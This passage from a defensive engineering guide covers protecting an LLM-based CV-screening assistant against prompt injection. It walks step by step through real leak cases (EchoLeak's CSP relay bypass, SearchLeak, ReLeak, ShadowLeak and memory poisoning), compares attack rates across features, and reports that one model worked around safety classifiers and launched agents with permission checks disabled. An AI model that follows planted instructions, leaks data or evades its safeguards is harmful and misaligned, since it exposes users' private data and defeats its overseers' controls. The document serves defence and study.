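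ARGUS blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks across four recent models, with a range of 61.1% to 100%. The agents still completed about 97% of harmless tasks. ARGUS is less predictable than a fixed list of rules because it uses a language model for cases that its simpler checks cannot settle. It would add little to the CV assistant, whose models run no commands, but it suits a coding agent that already has a shell.

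### What these systems do not prevent

Every scheme based on labels assumes that the initial labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that most systems trust whatever the user enters, including pasted text that a stranger wrote. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted is safer, because if a developer forgets a label, the system blocks a task and someone will notice.

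A second difficulty is that the content sometimes has to determine the action, as when a user wants every meeting request in an email added to a calendar. The system can limit the action to creating calendar entries, but it cannot verify which requests are genuine. CaMeL falls back on asking the user in such cases. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled way to determine which of these tasks can be made secure.

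These systems also let misleading text through. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the result to a colleague. One of the emails could make the isolated model write an empty summary, and FIDES would let the agent send it because no forbidden call is involved. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one valid option over another. Therefore, none of these systems protects the CV assistant's scores.

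Data can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose a program opens a page on one candidate's website only if a rival's score is above eight. The request contains no private data, but the website's owner learns something about the score from whether the visit happens. FIDES blocks only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues explain that blocking indirect flows would mean forbidding almost every outside call after the agent had read something private. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of them through errors that an attacker could trigger. The CV assistant avoids the leak in the example above by fetching every linked page before scoring begins.

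### Approval by a person

CaMeL and Progent both leave the decision about the candidate's new address to the recruiter, so their protection depends on the recruiter deciding well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people make such decisions. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from the raw invoices.

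Each participant used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

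More information clearly helped, although people took about twice as long to decide. The advantage of the last screen over the log is less certain. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where nearly every request is harmless and they may already have answered dozens that day.

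In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

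In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports an experiment in which letting users set rules in advance did not help. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved every action individually.

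Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules usually left the decision to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. The agent in this study overreached without an attacker, but an injected action would have reached the same approval prompt.

Asking people for approval less often therefore makes sense. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which code first blocks actions that are never acceptable, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.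 This is safe only if the developer has configured the sandbox correctly. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it gives the agent wider permissions that the user may forget about.

The CV assistant does not need approval to send the shortlist, because ordinary code has fixed the recipient. Sending interview times to a new address is rare enough to justify asking the recruiter for approval. The approval screen quotes the recruiter's request and shows the old and new addresses, the email that supplied the new one, and the exact message. If any of these change after the recruiter approves, the code requires approval again. The recruiter can also phone the candidate at the number on the original application, not one from the email.

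## Containing what the model's output can do

Permission checks control which tools the CV assistant can call, but the assistant also produces text that a browser displays, a database stores and a hiring manager reads. That text is as untrusted as the documents the model read. How much harm it can do depends on where it goes, because text that means nothing to a person can be a command to a browser or a database.

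Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Nobody can yet detect every injection, but an application can be coded never to load outside images, whatever the model writes. Microsoft compares this approach with the protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory bugs in ordinary software. OWASP ranks improper output handling last of its ten risks, yet it contributed to several leaks from Microsoft's assistant.

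### Web pages

In HTML, the character `<` starts a tag, which is an instruction to the browser. If the application inserts a model's answer into a page unchanged, the browser processes any tags in the answer, including ones that run a script with the recruiter's login. Encoding prevents this by replacing special characters with codes. If a candidate gives their name as `<b>Ann</b>`, the application sends `&lt;b&gt;Ann&lt;/b&gt;`, and the browser shows the name as typed.

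The right encoding depends on the destination. An encoder for web pages may turn O'Brien into `O&#39;Brien`, which would look wrong in a plain-text email. The application should therefore store the original and encode it each time it outputs the text.

Many chat applications let the model write Markdown, a notation for headings, lists, links and images, which they then convert to HTML. The CV assistant's summaries need only paragraphs, bold type and lists, so the application can remove everything else. It should do this after the conversion, because Markdown has several ways to write the same link and a filter on the raw text may miss one.

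Images need the strictest rule because a browser requests them without a click. The request sends any data in the image's address to whoever runs the server, even if the image doesn't exist. Checkmarx, a software security company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini does not display images from external addresses. Microsoft also blocked this kind of leak after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported one that used Markdown images.

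Links can leak data in the same way if someone clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. A phishing email made Copilot collect private messages and hide them as invisible characters in a link it asked the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

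The CV assistant can still show a candidate's portfolio link. Ordinary code extracted the address from the CV before any model read it, so the address can't contain another candidate's details. The site itself may be malicious, so the page should show the full address rather than a friendly label.

### Content security policy

A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a server sends with a web page and the browser enforces. It limits the damage if the application's own filter misses something. A page that displays summaries and needs no scripts could have this policy:

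`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; style-src 'self'; img-src 'self'; form-action 'self'`

The first rule blocks scripts, fonts, background connections and anything else the page might load. The next two make exceptions for style sheets and images from the company's own address. The last rule stops forms from sending data elsewhere, which `default-src` does not cover. If an image tag with an outside address gets through the filter, the browser blocks the request because the address is not on the list.

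A CSP does not stop a person from following an ordinary link, so the application still has to restrict links itself. An attacker can also get around the policy if a site on its list fetches any address that a visitor gives it, for example to show a preview. The browser can send that site a permitted request containing the attacker's address, and the site will then contact the attacker.

### EchoLeak

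This happened in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used this retrieval step to steal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee having to click on anything.

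The email covered several topics that employees often ask about. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of them, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. Instructions in the email made the model take the most sensitive information from its prompt and put it in an image's address. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent that information out. Anything in the prompt was at risk, including earlier conversation and retrieved files.

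Four safeguards failed:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile text away from the model | The email seemed to be addressing the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images | Keep outside addresses out of the answer | The filter missed some of Markdown's notations |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from contacting unknown sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched outside addresses on request |
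| References to sources | Show the employee which documents Copilot had used | The email asked that nobody refer to it |

The researchers got past these safeguards one at a time. Their first version needed the employee to click a link. They replaced the link with an image, but the CSP blocked it. They then searched the list of permitted sites for one that would forward a request. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service did so without an invitation. Ravia's published list has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site, so there were many services to try.

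Ravia argues that the underlying fault was letting an email from outside the company direct what the model did with internal data, and calls this an "LLM scope violation". The labels in CaMeL and FIDES address the same fault. The email was hard to spot because its instructions could have been meant for a human reader. A rule about outside text and internal data avoids this problem because it does not depend on wording. Ravia also says that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack.

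Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and that both companies published details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

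Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options that keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts, and began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. The first change restores a boundary between outside text and internal data, but also prevents some useful answers. The second is weaker on its own, because a model can write a new link even when the instructions it follows contain none.

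Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia agrees that earlier attacks had stolen data from chatbots, but points out that they either required the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile page or severely limited what the attacker could steal.

### Copilot leaks in 2026

Copilot had similar leaks the following year. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one that began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing a prompt. Copilot's search page ran the prompt as if the user had typed it. Copilot then searched the user's mail and put what it found into an image address.

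Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. Copilot displays answers while the model is still writing, so the browser had already loaded the image by then. Varonis therefore recommends cleaning output as the application displays it. For the CV assistant, the simplest solution is to wait for the whole summary and clean it before displaying it, since nobody needs to see it while the model is still writing.

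The CSP failed because it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at only 6.5.

The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found three more zero-click leaks, which Simonovich (2026) presented in *ReLeak* in December 2026. All three started with an email that the victim never opened. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the routes and dates.

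| What Copilot produced | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image in an answer | The browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server | 15 November |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link | Microsoft's own background software processed the file and contacted the address | 11 November |
| Python code | The code got around the network block on its sandbox | 17 September |

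Cato knows of no customers affected by these flaws. It sells AI security products, but the history of leaks through Bing supports its verdict that "too little progress has been made." Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis reported a leak through Bing in June 2026, and Cato reported another that summer. Microsoft has said that it looks for variants whenever someone reports a leak, so a company can miss variants even with that policy.

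Developers can avoid the relay problem by permitting as few sites as possible and checking whether any of them, including their own, fetches URLs for visitors. The CV assistant, for example, has a service that fetches portfolio pages. If browsers could reach that service at the company's own address, `img-src 'self'` would permit requests to it, and a planted image could use it as a relay, as happened with Bing. Only the application's internal code should be able to call the service.

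### Code and generated files

Suppose a recruiter asks for a chart of applicants by region, and the model writes a Python program to draw it. The application should run the program in a fresh, isolated environment that has limited network access and contains only the regions and the number of applicants from each. Because the environment holds no passwords, names or CVs, even a program that gets around the network limits can leak little data. Reading the program before running it is a poor defence because harmful code can look ordinary.

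Drawing a chart needs no network connection. If another task needs one, such as installing a package, the connection should go through a separate program that accepts only a short list of destinations. That program should run outside the environment, because code inside could change any rule stored there. The limits also have to cover address lookups, which the `ping` attack on Claude Code used to leak the keys. Code can also send data out through a permitted site that accepts uploads from strangers, so a private copy of approved packages is safer than a public code library. Copilot's sandbox was supposed to have no network access, so developers should try to send data out of their own sandbox before relying on it.

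Network limits matter for ordinary tools as well. In the ShadowLeak attack, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web. The agent found sensitive messages and visited a web address containing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this worked every time in repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, a CSP in the user's browser could not have stopped it, and the employer's monitoring software might never have recorded it. Only a limit where the request leaves the server would help. Such limits are hard to get right. Anthropic's design for preventing leaks through Claude's web-fetching tool had impressed Willison, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a flaw in it.

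Files that the model helps to create need their own checks, as the second ReLeak attack showed. If the CV assistant exports a shortlist as a spreadsheet, the program that opens it may treat a cell beginning with an equals sign as a formula, and some formulas contact outside addresses. The export code should store every value from a candidate as plain text and create no external links.

### Databases and other software

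A model can help a recruiter to search the candidate database without writing any SQL. If the recruiter asks for people with at least five years' experience, the model returns a few values in a fixed format, or schema:

`{"vacancy": 12, "min_years": 5, "sort_by": "score"}`

Ordinary code confirms that the recruiter may see vacancy 12, that `min_years` is a whole number from 0 to 50, that `sort_by` is on a list of permitted columns, and that there are no other fields. The code then runs a parameterised query that the developer wrote:

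`SELECT name, score FROM candidates WHERE vacancy = ? AND years >= ? ORDER BY score DESC`

The first two values fill the slots, but a slot can't hold a column name, so the code uses `sort_by` to choose one of several complete queries. The account that runs these queries can read the necessary columns but cannot change anything.

Parameterised queries offer no protection if the model writes the whole query, because the query itself may be hostile. A developer who needs that flexibility can run the model's queries through a read-only account that can access only the rows the recruiter is allowed to see, with limits on running time and the number of results. A hostile query can then retrieve only what the recruiter could have looked up anyway, but the application must still send the answer only to a safe destination.

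Schemas work for any program that receives a model's output, such as a calendar or a payroll system. They should set a type, range and maximum length for each field, and leave out any value the application already has. For example, the CV assistant's reading model never returns the candidate's reference number, because the code keeps track of whose CV it sent. If the model did return the number, one candidate's CV could change another's record.

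A reply can fit the schema and still be false. Code that compares fields with other records will miss a plausible falsehood, but it can catch some errors, such as 30 years of experience reported for someone who left school in 2021. Such a mismatch is a reason for a person to look at the CV, since the model may have misread a date.

### Other models and stored memory

Free text that goes to another model, or that the application saves for later, has to keep its untrusted label.

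CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, shows how long planted text can last. According to the United Nations University, asking Copilot to summarise a hostile web page could put an attacker's instructions in its memory. Those instructions survived password changes and moves to a new device, and could make later replies omit information or describe real security warnings as harmless. The only reliable remedy was to review and reset the memory by hand, which few users do. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch in August 2026.

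A model should not be able to write to memory while it is reading outside content. If an application must save something from a document, code should record which document it came from and when. If someone later discovers a hostile CV, the company can then delete everything derived from it. The CV assistant saves each candidate's three fields under that candidate's reference number and never loads them when scoring another candidate.

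### Human readers

Encoding, schemas and network limits don't stop a misleading sentence, because its form is valid. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, such as by leaking data or causing an unintended action. An injection that makes a summary flattering may do neither, so a developer who looks only for vulnerabilities by that definition could overlook it.

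Omissions are harder to notice than false praise. A summary that leaves out a two-year employment gap contains no false statement for a recruiter to check, and EchoLeak's email removed the one reference that might have made an employee suspicious.

If the application shows the recruiter the passage each value came from, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, ordinary code should first confirm that the reading model's quotation appears word for word in the CV. The page then shows the quotation, as encoded text, beside the value. The check catches quotations the model invented, but not lies in the CV or relevant passages the model ignored, so the recruiter still has to read the original before rejecting or inviting anyone.

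### The shortlist email

The CV assistant's shortlist email needs no approval because ordinary code writes it from a template and sends it to the stored address. For each candidate, the email lists a name, years of experience, degree level, score and a link to the candidate's record. The code builds the link from the reference number, and the hiring manager must log in to open the record.

The only free text in the email is the names, which candidates typed. The code removes line breaks from them, because a line break in a subject line or address field can add instructions for the mail server, such as another recipient. It also limits their length and holds back any name that contains a web address. Mail programs often turn web addresses into links even in plain text, and Microsoft warns that a phishing link sent from a genuine account passes the usual checks for forged senders.

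The company can't set a content security policy for the manager's mail program, so the email is plain text with no images. It also has no attachments, so the manager reads the CV in the recruitment software, which shows each page as an image.

The candidate whose portfolio calls her a leading expert may still rank first with nine out of ten. Her score is within the permitted range, the email went to the right person, and its links lead only to the company's own site. If the reading model quoted the claim that she is a leading expert, the manager will see it beside her score and can ask who wrote it. If the model quoted her job history instead, the manager has no sign that the claim affected her score.

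## Why protection differs between features, and how to even it out

The CV assistant now has a well-protected route from a candidate's upload to the shortlist email, but products rarely have only one route. Suppose the company adds a chat panel, where recruiters can attach a CV and ask questions about it, and a programming interface (API), through which recruitment agencies send CVs from their own software. The upload page, chat panel and API are each a feature, meaning a way into the product's model (some sources call this a surface). The same CV can now arrive through any of the three, but a check that exists only in the upload page's code doesn't cover the other two.

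### Attack rates by feature

Anthropic tests its models separately on writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares that model with three others. The table shows the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking, which means writing out their reasoning before acting.

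| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

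In auto mode, probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it, and a classifier can block dangerous tool calls.

The three tests differ, so a higher number in one column does not necessarily mean that feature is weaker. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, using attacks it had developed against earlier models. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios, and the attacker optimised against them directly. In the browser test, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, which Anthropic had selected so that the model always saw the attack.

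The choice of measure also matters. Attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded more than four times as often in the browser as in coding. But the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked was similar, at 81 of 129 (63%) in the browser and 23 of 40 (58%) in coding, though the coding attacker had twenty times as many tries at each scenario.

Differences in test difficulty cannot explain everything, however, because a harder browser test should make every model do worse to a similar degree. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 have similar attack success rates in coding. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about a third as often as those on Sonnet 5 in computer use, but about 32 times as often in the browser. A developer who had tested both models only as coding agents would not have seen these differences.

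The same setting can improve protection in one feature and weaken it in another. Turning off extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%, but lowered it in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%.

The safeguards were uneven too. Probes prevented 70% of the attacks on Opus 4.8 that would otherwise have succeeded in coding, but only 28% in computer use. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 71% and 35%. Mythos 5 showed the opposite pattern, but so few attacks on it succeeded in either setting that the comparison means little.

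The browser results leave out a common configuration, probes without auto mode. Anthropic ran that test in its product Claude Cowork, which always uses probes, even for customers who have not switched on auto mode. The card compares results without safeguards to results with auto mode, so the zeros do not apply to a customer who has only the probes.

Earlier models had larger gaps. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessors, reports that browser attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 119 of 148 test environments (80.41%) without safeguards and 11 (7.43%) with them. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking and 20.0% without.

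Comparing results from different releases is risky. Mythos Preview failed in one of 148 browser environments without safeguards, while its successor, Mythos 5, failed in 71 of 129 in the later test. The later attacks may have been better, the later model may have been weaker, or both. A developer replacing one model with another needs results for both models from the same test.

Anthropic reports results for other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on a benchmark that mixes coding, computer use and other tools. Readers can use those results to rank the models, but not to tell how evenly each company protects its features. Individual cases suggest that protection also varies between Google's products. Its Gemini chatbot does not display images from outside addresses, but its command-line assistant sent a user's calendar to an attacker in the image-scaling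 demonstration because a connected service approved every tool call.

Features also differ in how well they resist a hostile user. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 93.75% when operating a computer, while Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% and 84.68%. The two settings used different requests, but again the model that did better in one did worse in the other.

### The chat product and the bare interface

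Anthropic sells the same model through claude.ai, its chat product, and through an API. On claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt gives the model safety instructions, but developers using the API start without them. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in both setups, without the probes and monitoring it uses in production.

| Measure | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered without causing the harm | 96.34% | 98.54% |
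| Acceptable requests refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety conversations handled appropriately | 86% | 99% |
| Election conversations handled appropriately | 91% | 91% |

On single requests, the chat product gave about 22 fewer harmful answers per thousand and about four more unnecessary refusals. Results improved greatly for self-harm but did not change for elections. Before release, Anthropic had added instructions about self-harm to the system prompt, such as to avoid mentioning methods and to keep answers short.

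The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the claude.ai results come only from runs with extended thinking, while the API results average runs with and without it. Still, other releases show a similar pattern. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it had largely dealt with some weaknesses in child safety by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and was still working on them in model training. In September 2026, Anthropic also found that the chat product's safety instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

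These tests show that a product's protection does not come with the model. The CV assistant uses a model through an API, so its developer has to supply whatever instructions and checks it needs. An attack that fails on the provider's chat website may still work on the CV assistant. The tests used requests that are harmful in themselves, so they do not show how the chat product would treat a CV containing a hidden request for a high score.

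### Differences in tools, media and languages

Features read different material. An injection can reach a coding agent through a file or command output, whereas an agent that operates a computer receives much of its input as screenshots. A text-only classifier cannot inspect words in a screenshot unless another program extracts them first. This may help explain why Anthropic's probes protected Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 less in computer use, though the card gives no reason.

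The CV assistant's new features would have the same problem. Its upload page checks for hidden keywords by comparing a PDF's stored text with the words visible in the document. An agency that sends CVs through the API may extract the text first and discard the PDF, which makes this check impossible and leaves any hidden keywords looking like ordinary text.

Protection can also vary by language, and an average can hide this. Anthropic tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but published only one overall rate. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the API's 96.34% could come from six languages at 97.5% and one at 89.4%. An employer who receives CVs in Polish learns even less from this rate, because the test did not include Polish. Defences added around the model can have the same weakness. Google, for example, expected its text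 markers to work less well in some languages.

The harm a successful attack can do depends partly on what the feature lets its model do. The upload page's reading model can return only three fields. If the chat panel's model can search the candidate database and write free text, the same hidden sentence could do more harm there, even if both features use the same model and classifier.

### Schedules, delay and fallback models

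Some gaps exist because one part of a product can change faster than another. A company can rewrite a system prompt in a day, but correcting the model requires more training. Anthropic's child safety fixes therefore reached claude.ai first. API customers could add similar instructions, as Anthropic encourages, but only if they knew about the problem.

A vendor may fix different parts of one product at different times, as Microsoft did with the three ReLeak routes out of Copilot. Organisational causes are harder to observe from outside, but the CV assistant could develop the same problem if one team maintained the upload page and another built the chat panel a year later. The second team might copy the prompt without knowing which checks the upload page runs before using it.

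Features also differ in how much time they allow for checks. PhantomLint's check for hidden text takes about 44 seconds, which is fast enough for uploads but too slow for a recruiter who attaches a CV to a chat message and is waiting for a reply. A developer under pressure to make the chat faster may leave out this check or use a smaller classifier, which gives the chat weaker protection than uploads.

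Some products also answer certain requests with a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands over to the less capable Opus 4.8 for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. This is a sensible way to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it, but Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack in coding. With probes on, attacks on it succeeded 2.09% of the time, compared with 0.41% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5.

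Opus 5 can also fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the combination behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment, but still considers it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing serious harm. That reasoning concerns misuse and alignment, so it does not establish how well the combination resists injections. Developers should therefore test a fallback model as if it were a separate feature and give it the same tool restrictions as the main model.

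### Deliberate differences

A company may have good reasons to protect features unequally. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. The only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, primarily in cybersecurity and biology (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards in those areas allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

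The type of content can also justify a difference in protection. Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the files that computers run. Programmers have to find flaws in their own source code to fix them, whereas people searching a compiled program are more often attackers. Anthropic accepts that this rule will block some legitimate work.

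Both decisions have a stated reason and a defined scope, so outsiders can argue with them. A gap left because nobody thought about a feature has neither. For the CV assistant, the company might legitimately set a higher upload limit for an agency that has signed a contract. The contract doesn't justify skipping the checks on the documents, because it identifies only who is calling the API, and the agency's CVs still come from candidates the company does not know.

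### Why the weakest feature matters most

Unequal protection matters more because the chat panel, the upload page and the agency API all use the same candidate database. An attacker who wants something from it needs only one of them to fail.

Suppose an attacker can reach *n* features, and a single attempt through feature *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. If the outcomes are independent, one attempt through each succeeds somewhere with probability

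P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

P can never be lower than the largest *p*ᵢ, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Suppose the rates are 0.2% for the upload page, 0.4% for the API and 30% for the chat panel. The average is about 10%, but P is 30.4%. Making the upload page and API perfect would lower P only to 30%, while reducing the chat panel's rate to 1% would lower P to 1.6%, even with the other two unchanged.

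Attackers can't always choose their route. A candidate can't log in to the chat panel, but their CV reaches it when a recruiter attaches the file. A misbehaving agency can use both its own API access and the public CV submission page.

A weak feature can damage shared data as well as leak it. If the agency API stored CVs without removing hidden text, the overnight scoring job would read that text from the company's own database. The text might then raise the candidate's score even if the job had an excellent prompt and strict permissions. If the API also left out the "untrusted" label, any defence that relied on labels would treat the CV as company data.

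If a feature can't be made as safe as the others, the developer can limit the data it can access. The chat panel could work from a copy of one vacancy's records, without contact details, instead of the whole database. It would still be easier to attack than the other features, but a successful attack would reveal much less.

### An inventory of entry points

The first step is to find every feature that calls a model. The people who built the CV assistant can list the ones they remember, but searching the code for calls to the model provider and checking the provider's bill are more reliable. If each feature has its own access key, a charge on an unlisted key reveals a feature that nobody mentioned. People often forget scheduled jobs, internal administration pages, test servers connected to real data, and old versions of an app that are still in use.

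For each feature, the inventory lists who can put text into it, what its model can access and where its output goes. A threat model covers the same questions, but here the developer compares the answers across features.

| Feature | Who can supply text | What the model can reach | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload page | Candidates and anyone who edits their linked pages | One candidate's documents | Three checked fields in the database |
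| Agency API | Agencies and their candidates | The documents in that request | Scores in the database and the agency's software |
| Recruiter chat | Recruiters, and candidates through attached or stored CVs | Records the recruiter may see | Free text on a web page |
| Overnight scoring | Candidates, through stored CVs | One candidate at a time from one vacancy | Three checked fields in the database |

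The table shows that candidates can supply text to all four features, although they can open only the upload page. Only the chat panel produces free text. Each row needs an owner, the names of the model and any fallback model, a list of tools, and the date of the last test.

### A shared minimum in one place

The company then has to decide which rules every feature must follow, however small the feature. If each team implements these rules separately, the versions will become inconsistent, so each rule should have one implementation that all features use.

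For the CV assistant, a single intake service can receive every document, whether from the upload page, the API or the chat panel. The service converts the file, compares visible and hidden text if the document has a rendered page, attaches the "untrusted" label and stores the result. Features may read only the stored version. If a recruiter asks in chat about a CV that arrived last week, the slow checks are already complete. For a new attachment, the panel can show that the check is still running and answer other questions until it finishes.

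A separate service, usually called a gateway, handles all calls to the model. Only the gateway has the provider's access key, so a new feature can't call the model any other way. The gateway puts each piece of text in the right role, adds the marks, runs the screening classifier and enforces token limits. The permission checks belong with the tools and the database, where they apply no matter which feature made the request. One display component cleans the model's output for every web page.

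A feature may add rules to this minimum but may not remove any. The gateway can enforce this with the test that Progent applies to updated rules, accepting a feature's settings only if they allow nothing that the common rules forbid. In Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, a team that gives an agent one guardrail setting of its own can unknowingly lose all of the model's guardrail settings.

The model must also be unable to disable or bypass these services. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card for those models, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a task. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it launched additional agents with permission checks disabled. Such an agent is a new entry point that no inventory lists, but it still gets the shared minimum protection if it has to use the gateway.

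Anthropic's browser results suggest that a common layer of protection can greatly reduce the differences between models. Without safeguards, attack success with extended thinking ranged from 0.93% to 31.5% across the four models. With auto mode, three models had no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts, and the fourth had one. Anthropic does not report separately on attacks revised to defeat auto mode, so the results may overstate its protection against an attacker who studied it. Still, a company that had put such a layer in front of all four models would have depended much less on which model it chose.

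Where the same setting would affect features differently, the minimum should specify a result instead. A classifier threshold chosen for emails is one such setting, because one detector Liu tested rarely flagged business emails but flagged most tool results in a customer service simulation. The rule for the CV assistant could require every feature to screen documents and wrongly flag at most one clean submission in a hundred. Each team would then set its own threshold and show the evidence for it.

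Because the features share services, a bug or outage in the intake service affects every feature at once. The company can try each new version on a small share of CVs first, and queue submissions while a service is down. It should not let features skip the service during an outage, because an attacker may be able to cause one.

### Stricter rules where more is at stake

The minimum protection has to be practical for the simplest feature, so it will be too weak for some others. The Agents Rule of Two can help identify those features. The overnight job reads untrusted CVs and changes scores, but it handles one candidate at a time and can return only fixed fields. The chat panel reads CVs and private records, and becomes much more dangerous if it can send anything out.

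The company could therefore add rules to both the chat panel and the agency API. In the chat panel, opening a CV would end the session's access to other candidates' records, and the panel would display no outside links or images. Questions that need several CVs would go through separate reading sessions that return fixed fields. In the agency API, each agency's key would give access only to the candidates that agency submitted, and the API would return a score without a model-written explanation.

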